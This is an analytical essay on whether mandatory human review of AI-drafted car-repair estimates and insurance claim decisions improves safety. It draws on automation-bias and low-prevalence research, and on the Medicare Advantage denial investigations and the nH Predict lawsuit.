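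### Hidden harm and the harm done by delay

The Seebachans' glued roof shows how serious a hidden fault can be, but the second premise leaves out the harm that review can do. Compulsory review delays every claim, including those with nothing wrong, and waiting for a repair or treatment can also hurt people.

Some drivers would wait a long time for a reviewer. Fincher says an adjuster can have up to 100 claims open at once. At the same webinar, Bill Brower of Solera described calling an insurer about his own claim. An automated system recognised his number and found his file, but transferred him to an adjuster who wasn't available. He couldn't reach anyone else.

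Brower also described a body shop where AI helped staff write estimates in 15 to 20 minutes, while the customer was still there, instead of hours or days later. Repair time from start to finish fell by 25%. This is one shop, described by a supplier, and its employees were still involved in the estimates. The example shows that faster drafting saves time, but it gives no reason to think that removing the human check would save much more.

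A review delays a repair mainly by making it wait in a queue. FenderBender's *SCRS Study*, which used data from around 2013, found that a job with 30 hours of labour took about 15 days. Ten minutes of checking would hardly affect that, but two days in a queue would lengthen it by 13%. Disagreements between people also cause delays. One repair shop brought more than thirty lawsuits between 2010 and 2024 over insurers paying less than it had billed, according to the Vermont Department of Financial Regulation.

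For most drivers, a delay means inconvenience and the cost of a rental car. They notice the delay and can complain, and Vermont, for example, limits how long insurers can take to respond to claims and settle them. A driver with a badly aimed radar has no similar warning of the fault, which is a good reason to accept some delay to find it.

Requiring human review is harder to justify when the delay is dangerous, for instance if the owner keeps driving a car with damaged brakes. Reviewers can avoid some of the delay by checking the repair plan while the shop waits for parts, as long as they finish before the technician puts the car back together. If an injured driver needs a neck scan, software could approve it immediately and pass the claim to a person only if it would otherwise recommend a refusal.

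### How many errors a reviewer has to catch

Whether a reviewer catches enough errors depends partly on the reviewer's detection rate. If software drafts 10,000 estimates and 4% of them omit a safety operation, a reviewer who catches 70% of those 400 omissions leaves 120, while one who catches 25% leaves 300. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true omission rate and measured detection rates vary with the task.

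Reviewers also introduce errors. An appraiser might delete a necessary calibration, thinking it duplicates another line. If that happens to 0.5% of the 9,600 sound estimates, the review adds 48 faulty ones. The better reviewer then leaves 168 faulty estimates and the weaker one leaves 348. Both are below the original 400, so even the weaker reviewer makes repairs somewhat safer.

The general condition uses three quantities:

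- *e* is the share of estimates that omit a needed safety operation before review.
- *d* is the share of those omissions that the reviewer finds and corrects.
- *f* is the share of sound estimates from which the reviewer wrongly removes a needed operation.

Out of *N* estimates, the review corrects *N* × *e* × *d* and spoils *N* × (1 − *e*) × *f*. If every error does equal harm, review has a net benefit when

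*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

When *e* is 4% and *f* is 0.5%, the right-hand side is 0.0048, so the reviewer has to catch more than 12% of the omissions. This threshold is low, but it rises as the software improves.

Suppose the software now omits a safety operation in only 0.4% of estimates, or 40 out of 10,000. A reviewer who finds all 40 but wrongly removes an operation from 0.5% of the other 9,960 creates about 50 new errors. The insurer then has about 50 faulty estimates, compared with 40 without review.

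Solving the condition for *e* gives *e* > *f* / (*d* + *f*), the error rate above which review helps. With *f* at 0.5%, the thresholds are:

| Share of omissions the reviewer catches | Review helps if the software's error rate is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50% |
| 70% | 0.71% |
| 25% | 1.96% |

This is a serious objection to requiring review of every estimate, because skill at finding omissions doesn't guarantee a benefit. The best reply is that employers and regulators can reduce *f*. For example, they could let reviewers add safety operations freely but require them to cite the manufacturer's repair procedure before deleting one. If *f* were close to zero, almost any reviewer would reduce the number of omissions. The main drawback would be some unnecessary work.

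Without such a rule, *f* depends partly on what the reviewer's employer rewards. A reviewer with savings targets would have a reason to delete operations and little reason to add them. In a comment to Washington State's insurance regulator, the repairers' group WICRA (2025) accused insurers of steering customers to shops that agree to cut costs, often at the expense of safety. The accusation isn't proof, and WICRA's members compete with those shops.

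The share of omissions caught also depends on what the reviewer checks. In *InsClaimBench*, between 48% and 67% of all cases had a correct decision about whether to pay but at least one mistake in applying the rules. A reviewer who checked only the final decision would have missed those mistakes. Similarly, an estimate can have a reasonable total but omit a calibration. The formula also treats *d* as independent of *e*, but people may check less carefully when the software is usually right.

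The assumption of equal harm is also a simplification. If a wrong removal does *k* times as much harm as an original omission, the right-hand side becomes *k* × (1 − *e*) × *f*. For a reviewer who occasionally deletes a scan that looks redundant but catches missing radar calibrations, *k* might be well below 1, and review would then help at lower error rates than the table shows.

The same numbers give a rough measure of how much waiting it takes to prevent one faulty estimate. If review adds a day to each of the 10,000 repairs, drivers wait 10,000 extra days. With *e* at 4%, the reviewer who catches 70% prevents a net 232 faulty estimates, or one for about every 43 days of waiting. The reviewer who catches 25% prevents a net 52, or one for about every 192 days. Most faulty estimates will never injure anyone, so 192 days looks too long for preventing a minor omission, though perhaps not for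 preventing a disabled automatic brake. An insurer could reduce the waiting by sending only some claims to a person, but *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) treats what should trigger human oversight as a question that still needs research.

### Someone to answer for the decision

When a repair injures someone, a court will want to know who chose the method and why. Software can't pay damages or lose a licence. A person who approved the plan can explain the reasons for it, and may take more care knowing they might have to.

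But companies can also be held responsible for decisions, including automated ones. In the Seebachans' case, the jury assigned most of the fault to the shop as a business, even though a supervisor had approved the adhesive. Vermont requires insurers that deny a claim to explain the specific legal, contractual or factual basis. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that an insurer couldn't decide on its own how much it owed for a repair when the policy didn't give it that power. Both rules could apply to an insurer even if no one had reviewed the claim.

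Naming a reviewer can even make responsibility less fair. If an insurer gives an appraiser two minutes per estimate, the appraiser may be blamed for an omission nobody could have found in that time, while the managers who set the pace are not. Vermont's legislature asked its insurance regulator to examine how far an insurer's control over a repair should affect its liability, which focuses on who has the power to change the outcome. The need to hold someone accountable is therefore a good argument for clear rules on liability and explanations, but a weaker one for having a person approve every estimate.

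### Deciding or only checking

Requiring a qualified person to decide is stronger than requiring a person to check an automated decision. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) describes a system for car warranty claims in which the model suggests the next step and the adjuster decides. Under a stricter rule, the estimator would write the whole repair plan without an automated draft.

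Which of these is safer depends on how often people make the same omissions when they work alone. Suppose estimators leave out a safety operation in 6% of the plans they write from scratch. Out of 10,000 plans, 600 would be faulty, compared with 400 for the software alone and 168 for the software plus the better reviewer. Having people check the software's plans would then be safest, even though they are less accurate than the software, because they catch many of its mistakes. But if estimators omitted an operation in only 1% of the plans they wrote from scratch, 100 would be faulty, and giving them an automated draft to check would make repairs less safe.

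## Automation complacency and automation bias

Psychologists describe two reasons a reviewer might let the software's mistakes through. Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little because it is usually right. Automation bias is giving an automated recommendation more weight than the other available evidence warrants.

A missed error doesn't prove automation complacency or automation bias. Suppose software gets the labour time for a door skin right 999 times in 1,000, and each mistake costs $20. An appraiser who never checks those times will miss a few mistakes, but trusting the software is justified because checking would cost more than it saved. Never checking is much harder to defend for radar calibrations, where a mistake could injure someone.

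Overload can also look like complacency. An appraiser with two minutes per estimate will miss omissions whether software or a person wrote the draft. To tell the two apart, an experiment has to keep the workload constant and change only the automation, by removing it or varying its reliability.

*Automation*, Skitka's report on psychology experiments for NASA, describes two kinds of mistake that can follow. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. For the car with the cracked bumper, approving a draft that lacks the radar calibration would be an omission error. It would be a commission error if the shop had listed the calibration, the insurer's software marked it as a duplicate, and an adjuster deleted it even though the carmaker's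 procedure was on file.

Researchers differ in how they apply the two terms to these mistakes. Skitka counts both as automation bias, whereas *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links wrong advice to bias and missing advice to complacency. The second usage suits repair estimates better, because a reviewer has no recommendation to defer to when a line is missing.

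### Why people check less

Competition for attention is the best-supported explanation for complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand, managed the fuel and had to catch any malfunctions missed by an automatic routine that checked for them. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, either high or low, for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching malfunctions it missed.

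Both groups had the same work to do, so overload alone can't explain the gap between them. When monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied, so the failures were evidently noticeable. When people also had other work, those whose routine had constant reliability seem to have checked it too rarely.

People also come to trust a system more when it gets something right and less when they notice a mistake. Unnoticed mistakes look like correct results, so an appraiser who never hears about missing calibrations could come to believe that the software always includes them. How an employer describes the software may matter too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who heard that an AI was wrong 20% of the time accepted fewer of its errors than people who heard that it was correct 80% of the time.

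Seeing the software fail can make people more careful, but possibly not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent that did coding tasks, some of which contained hidden defects. Participants resolved 12 of 24 defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. These numbers are small, and the paper treats the effect as suggestive. Participants who missed a defect were often very confident in the result, so a reviewer's confidence may be a poor guide to whether the check worked.

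Anchoring is a different mechanism because it can affect someone who checks every line. People who start from a given figure tend to adjust it too little. If a draft estimate allows three hours for a dent, an appraiser who would have written five without seeing the draft might change it to four and feel that the review had been thorough.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) looked for anchoring and automation bias in pathologists. The pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, saw an AI's figure, and could then revise their estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, their first estimate and the AI's figure were on opposite sides of a 25% threshold, and they switched to the AI's side. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times.

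Those 38 cases are about 7% of all 560 assessments, but that total includes assessments in which the AI's advice was right, so the rate among assessments with wrong advice was higher. The count also excludes smaller shifts that didn't cross the threshold. Time pressure didn't change how often these mistakes occurred, but it appeared to make them more severe.

### The flight-simulation experiments

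The clearest measurement of omission and commission errors comes from an experiment with 80 undergraduates, half of whom had an automated aid. All tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Over eight trials, they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. The aid announced events and told students which button to press, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

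| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce (any response counted) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The unaided group apparently got nearly all of the six events with wrong instructions right. This estimate comes from subtracting the other rows from the total, because Skitka gives no separate score for that group on those events. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

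In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students with an automated aid gave more correct responses over all 100 events than students without one. The aid gained them about 11 correct responses on ordinary events and lost them about 6 on the twelve events where it failed. The abstract reports that the unaided students did better, but this is true only of those twelve events. If a mistake on one of the twelve had done twice as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event, the aided students would have been better off without the aid.

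The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, yet they still failed to check it against gauges they knew were accurate. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to doubt that naming a human reviewer makes that person feel responsible for what the software leaves out.

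These students took part for course credit and had little at stake. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that experts also show both complacency and bias. They found that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, that training and instructions don't prevent bias, and that teams are susceptible as well as individuals. They regarded complacency and bias as overlapping effects of how people allocate attention.

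Their conclusion about training needs a small qualification. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that those who had both errors explained to them beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given the usual training. The explanation had no effect on omission errors, which are the greater concern when an estimate leaves out a calibration.

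### Rare errors and long sessions

People also miss rare errors when no automation is involved. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that miss rates in visual searches have risen from 10% to 30% or 40% solely because experimenters made the targets rarer. People can still tell targets from non-targets about as well as before, but they need more evidence before they call something a target. According to a leading model, they also stop searching sooner. False alarms usually fall too, so the reviewer may appear to be improving.

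Earlier research had found much the same pattern in professionals as in novices. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and drivers notice fewer road hazards when hazards become rare. The paper also reports that most attempts to reduce the effect have had little success.

Adding more reviewers does not necessarily solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes an image-labelling experiment in which individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the images contained one. Combining several people's answers made the miss rate worse, because a majority vote misses even more targets when each person misses more than half. If three people each independently miss a target 55% of the time, a majority of them will miss it about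 57% of the time. Counting a target as found when any one of them reports it would lower the miss rate to 17%, but would cause more false alarms.

The effect depends on the task, though, and particularly on whether people get feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people looked for road hazards or abnormal blood cells. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report them, but only if they learned after each case whether they had been right. People apparently learn to expect nothing after a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count borderline cases as targets.

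Since the Second World War, when radar operators began missing aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes, experiments have repeatedly found that people miss more the longer they keep watch. This related finding did not carry over well from the laboratory to real work. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for the decline among 360 experts who had read the mammograms of more than a million women in English breast screening. Cancer was a very rare target, detected in 0.82% of the women.

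The share of cancers the experts found did not change as they read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break. Their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. These experts chose their own pace and breaks, unlike most people in laboratory experiments. An earlier Norwegian study found a small fall in detected cancers, so the result may not hold everywhere. The result also concerns only tiredness within a session, so an expert could miss the same share of rare cancers in the first hour as in the third, and the study would show no decline.

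### Professionals who receive wrong advice from AI

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to establish the system's credibility and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

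When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience helped a good deal, but the share for very experienced radiologists still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Real products may make fewer or more obvious mistakes, so the experiment shows how far people can be misled but is weak evidence of how often this happens in a clinic.

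More recent trials use advice from language models. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 physicians in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

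Physicians offered the altered advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap averaged 14 points across all six cases. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the errors.

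But the trial had no group without AI. Physicians who received wrong advice lacked the help that the others got from correct advice, so they would have scored lower even if they had ignored every error. The 14-point difference therefore combines automation bias with the absence of correct advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up with 72 physicians and planted errors in advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Cues about the advice's reliability raised scores by 7.6 points, so part of the loss seems avoidable.

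Agreement with wrong advice doesn't prove automation bias either, because a misleading case can lead a person and the software to the same wrong answer independently. An insurer that counts how often its appraisers agree with wrong drafts also needs to know how often appraisers make the same mistakes without a draft. Live work may also differ from these tests. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised trials of language-model advice have used written cases or structured tasks, rather than consultations in which the physician is still gathering information.

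Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes software makes on its own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used a language model's own mistakes. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, then saw the model's answers with cited sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 correct ones.

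When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time. The figure was 92% (23 of 25 cases) when the physician thought that none of the citations supported the model's wrong answer, and 34.8% (8 of 23) when at least one seemed to support it. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the errors that seemed supported may also have been harder to recognise. Relying on a source that seems to confirm an answer is reasonable, so this kind of mistake is hard to prevent by telling people to be sceptical. An insurer's software that attaches a reason code to a rejected calibration could have a similar effect on an adjuster.

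Professional training may offer some protection. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a breast-imaging simulation with 20 radiology residents at two levels of training. Training level had a marked protective effect, with an odds ratio of 0.09 (1 would mean no effect), but the size of that effect is very uncertain with so few residents.

Some of this deference may be to advice in general rather than to machines. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a radiologist. If so, a senior estimator would also defer too much to a junior estimator's draft, and replacing the software with a junior estimator would not remove the problem.

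The size of the effect varies widely between studies, but its direction is fairly consistent. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that analysed correct and incorrect AI advice separately. Incorrect advice often reduced performance, though experts and more self-confident people were less susceptible. People also agreed with incorrect recommendations less often than with correct ones, so they were not accepting whatever the AI produced.

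### When people reject good advice

A reviewer who resists wrong advice may also resist correct advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right 95.9% of the time. In the 104 cases where they rejected it, they were right 31.7% of the time. Professors rejected the AI's answer in about a third of disagreements, more often than trainees did, and were wrong in more than half of the cases where they rejected it.

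*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that endoscopists looking for early cancer in the oesophagus disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

Under-reliance could explain why access to a good model sometimes helps people so little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared 50 physicians who had either GPT-4 and conventional resources or conventional resources alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model may have ignored good answers or not known how to ask for them.

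Later trials were more favourable to combining physicians with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2025 trial in which physicians with GPT-4 made better patient-care decisions but took longer, and a 2026 trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether physicians consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Physicians with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone in either trial.

The same may be true of the dermatologists. The model was right on 87.5% of the 192 questions for which Chanda and colleagues give enough detail, while the physicians' final answers were right 82.6% of the time in the whole study. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different questions.

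These results agree with a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, mainly in decision-making tasks. Combining them tended to help when the people alone outperformed the AI. The meta-analysis predates current models, and as AI improves, people are less likely to outperform it on tasks where both have the same information.

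Human review can still be useful. In most of these experiments, the person and the software worked from the same case description, and the person had to choose the best answer. The results are therefore more discouraging for a desk appraiser, who sees only the photos, than for a technician who has removed the bumper and can see what is behind it.

### Checking a repair estimate

None of these experiments involved repair estimators, and their error rates can't be applied directly to repair estimates. In the flight simulation, the accurate gauges were always on the screen, so the students could spot a wrong instruction at a glance. An appraiser who suspects that a calibration is missing has to find the carmaker's procedure for that model and read it. Appraisers may therefore check less often than the students did. But with a written procedure, an appraiser compares two lists instead of searching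 for something unusual, and that should depend less on vigilance.

Appraisers also have more time than the students, whose gauges returned to normal after ten seconds. The breast-screening results suggest that experts who control their own pace can work for a couple of hours without starting to miss more, but that may not apply to an appraiser with a quota. Complacency appeared when people had to fly the simulated aircraft while monitoring the automatic routine, and an appraiser who also answers calls from shops and drivers is in much the same position.

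Appraisers hear about some errors in repair estimates but not others. When the software's draft misses a bent bracket, the shop usually sends a supplement, so the appraiser learns that the software overlooks hidden damage. If the draft omits a calibration and the shop doesn't notice, the appraiser doesn't hear about it. Appraisers would then learn from experience to distrust the software about costs and trust it about calibrations, without evidence that it deserves that trust. The lack of feedback might make them somewhat less reluctant to report rare targets, but that finding comes from tasks in which people were looking for the target, and appraisers who trust the software may not be looking for missing calibrations.

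The published trials probably overstate how often reviewers catch errors, because errors are rarer in practice. In the Pakistani trial, half of the altered group's recommendations were wrong, so an attentive physician could have become suspicious within an hour. If software omits a safety operation in 1% of estimates, an appraiser might approve a hundred drafts before seeing one omission.

Suppose an appraiser catches 90% of omissions in a test where half the drafts are faulty, but only 65% in everyday work, a drop about as large as the one in the search experiments. Out of 10,000 estimates with 100 omissions, the appraiser would correct 65 instead of 90. If the appraiser also wrongly deletes a needed operation from 0.5% of the sound estimates, that adds about 50 faults. At the test's catch rate, the net gain would be about 40 safer repairs, but the real gain would be about 15.

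## Evidence on human reviewers in claims handling

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how well adjusters, appraisers or fraud investigators check AI output in motor claims, and the other evidence on motor claims is little beyond remarks by suppliers and complaints by adjusters. The best evidence on claims reviewers comes from American health insurance, where government investigators have audited case files and obtained insurers' internal documents. Appeal statistics are weaker evidence because they cover only the denials that patients contest. Lawsuits over automated denials are also weaker because they still consist mostly of allegations.

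### Direct evidence from motor claims

PwC's *How AI helps insurance claims estimators boost efficiency* describes models that the consultancy built to detect and classify damage for a car insurer's estimators. PwC identified possible efficiency savings of 29% if the whole team used the models. The paper does not report how many errors the estimators caught or missed.

An insurer could measure its override rate, the share of automated recommendations that its reviewers change. No motor insurer seems to publish one, and the rate would be hard to interpret without knowing how many recommendations were wrong. An appraiser who changes 5% of recommendations may be doing well if 5% are wrong, but is doing badly if 20% are. Collins also points out in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that an experimenter who can observe only disagreement with the AI can't distinguish between people who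 adjust too little from its figure and people who defer to it unless they see a clear reason not to.

Fraud scores are difficult to evaluate because, as *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) explains, insurers observe fraud only in the claims they investigate. If they investigate only claims with high scores, they never learn how many fraudulent claims had low scores, or whether an experienced investigator would have spotted them.

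Adjusters' own accounts are mostly unfavourable. In the WIRED article *You Know Who Really Hates AI?*, Taylor (2026) interviewed Ahmad Jackson, who worked in claims at a major insurer. Jackson found invented details in AI summaries of claims, and sometimes passed them on to claimants or their lawyers before he noticed. This is one person's account. A summary saves time only if the adjuster doesn't reread the whole file, but without rereading it the adjuster may be unable to spot an invented detail.

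Claims Journal (2026) reports that 98% of adjusters' comments about AI on the job-review site Glassdoor were critical between June 2025 and May 2026, compared with 53% across all jobs. People who post about AI may be angrier than their colleagues. Someone who dislikes the software may still not check it carefully. The students in the flight-simulation experiment, for example, underestimated their automated aid's reliability and still followed its wrong instructions.

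Adjusters may also lack training in when to override an AI. Claims Journal's *The Adjuster's Year Ahead* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that almost nobody formally teaches them this or how to record their reasons. It adds that AI is taking over the simple claims on which junior adjusters used to learn. If so, future reviewers may have less experience to help them when an AI's draft looks wrong.

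### Three explanations for quick approval

Suppose an appraiser approves a draft estimate in 30 seconds and doesn't notice that it leaves out the radar calibration. The appraiser may be complacent, or may be rushing to finish 60 more drafts that day. The appraiser may also have a target that rewards agreement with the software, so that questioning a draft means losing a bonus or a good performance review.

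These problems call for different remedies. Regular tests with planted errors might make a complacent appraiser more careful, but they won't give an overloaded appraiser more time. Cutting the caseload won't help much if the appraiser still loses money for every change.

An insurer could test whether appraisers miss errors because of workload, incentives or complacency by changing one condition at a time. If appraisers catch more errors when they have fewer drafts to review, workload is at least part of the problem. If they identify errors in an anonymous test but approve the same errors in live work, the likely cause is what their employer rewards. If they still miss errors with plenty of time and no target, complacency becomes more plausible, although they may lack the knowledge to spot them. No insurer seems to have published such a test, so the evidence for each explanation is circumstantial.

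### The Senate investigation of Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. They often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve treatment before the patient receives it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) examined how the three largest of these insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, handled requests for post-acute care, which is nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. The subcommittee's majority staff wrote the report, so it gives one party's interpretation, but the evidence is unusually good because it comes from more than 280,000 pages of company documents.

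UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, while its denial rate for all requests barely changed. It was then testing software to speed up reviews, including a model that either approved a request automatically or set it aside for a person to review. Minutes from 2021 record that reviews became faster in initial tests and that denials increased. Clinicians using the model, not the model itself, issued the extra denials.

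UnitedHealthcare said that the original review had missed evidence against the requests and that these clinicians had found it. If so, the software improved the decisions. But the clinicians may also have looked harder for reasons to refuse once the model had set a case aside. The company could have tested this by asking other clinicians, who didn't know the model's output, to judge the same requests. The subcommittee describes no such comparison, so the higher denial rate doesn't establish automation bias.

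A second tool pointed clinicians to relevant evidence in the patient's file and cut six to ten minutes from each review. When members of an internal committee asked whether it might introduce bias, they were told that the doctor or nurse had to verify the evidence. This safeguard is incomplete because a clinician can confirm every passage the software highlights and still miss relevant evidence it did not highlight.

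The CVS documents contain better evidence of workload. In January 2019 the company projected that requests in the division handling Medicare Advantage would grow 16% that year, while the clinical team reviewing them would shrink from 242 people to 220. Without more automation, each reviewer would have had about 28% more requests. CVS was planning to automate approvals, but one of its main projects didn't start until August 2020, and then covered only a limited number of procedures. The documents don't show how long reviewers spent on each case or whether their accuracy fell.

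CVS also had a much stronger financial reason to deny requests than to process them quickly. In October 2022 it estimated that automatic approvals of hospital and other inpatient admissions could save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs. Denials of such admissions had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs. These figures cover all of CVS's types of insurance, and some of the denials were presumably correct.

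The way CVS measured its software's errors could have hidden mistakes by its staff. In tests of a model for approving admissions, CVS counted an error when the model approved a request that CVS personnel thought the company should have denied. If the staff were wrong and the patient needed the care, the model's correct approval still counted as an error. CVS did not use this model for admission decisions during the years the subcommittee studied.

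Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients with serious, lasting illness, grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022, with no clear link to software. In late 2021, Humana held training sessions for more than 100 reviewers that stressed the high cost of these hospitals and included ways to explain denials to doctors. The subcommittee suggests that this emphasis on cost led to more denials.

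The 54% figure overstates the change, because Humana had relaxed some of its requirements during the pandemic. The 2022 rate was only 7% above the 2019 rate. Still, the case illustrates that an employer can influence reviewers directly, through training and what it emphasises, even when a rule puts a person in charge of the decision.

### nH Predict

UnitedHealthcare's denials rose while it was using naviHealth, a company its parent group acquired in 2020. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database.

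In November 2023, families of former patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023) reported that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 and had fractured his leg and ankle. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reported that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of Lokken's rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

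The complaint alleges that the company relied on the algorithm despite knowing that about 90% of appeals against these denials succeeded and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Potter, a critic of health insurers, also says internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

The Senate investigation supports parts of this account. It includes a naviHealth document that predicted 16.6 days of care for one patient, whose lawyer says the denial came on day 17. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy, also rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, naviHealth's first full year of managing those requests. But one patient's file and the timing of the increase don't prove that the algorithm caused it.

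UnitedHealthcare disputes part of the account. A January 2022 company presentation said that a care coordinator used nH Predict to determine where a patient should go after leaving the hospital. The company told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions. It also maintains that only human reviewers can issue final denials.

No court has yet decided whether the main allegations are true. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that the case could proceed on claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts with patients. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over information about how it built nH Predict and whether it designed the tool to replace doctors. By late September 2026, the case was moving towards a decision on whether the families could represent a wider class of patients.

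If the 1% target worked as described, the use of nH Predict is the clearest example of an employer rewarding staff for agreeing with software. A coordinator who noticed that a patient needed another week would still have a reason to follow the prediction, and training in scepticism wouldn't remove that reason. However, the evidence for the target comes from press reports of internal documents, and the Senate staff also relied on press reports when they described such performance goals.

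### What successful appeals can and can't show

The complaint's 90% figure is the share of appeals that succeeded, though many people have repeated it as nH Predict's error rate. Most patients never appeal, and nobody knows how many of their denials were wrong.

More recent official figures have the same limitation. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests for skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

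Patients appealed 18 of every 100 denials and won about 17 of those appeals. If every appeal was decided correctly, between 17% and 99% of all denials were wrong, because the 82 that patients didn't appeal could all have been right or all have been wrong.

More generally, if patients appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *r* of those appeals, the share of all denials that were wrong lies between *a* × *r* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*). The table shows these bounds for four sets of figures. The figures for all Medicare Advantage requests come from Potter, and those for plans sold on the US public insurance marketplaces come from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*.

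| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals won | Possible share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2023 | about 12% | over 80% | about 10% to 98% |
| Marketplace plans, 2024 | under 1% | about 34% | under 1% to over 99% |
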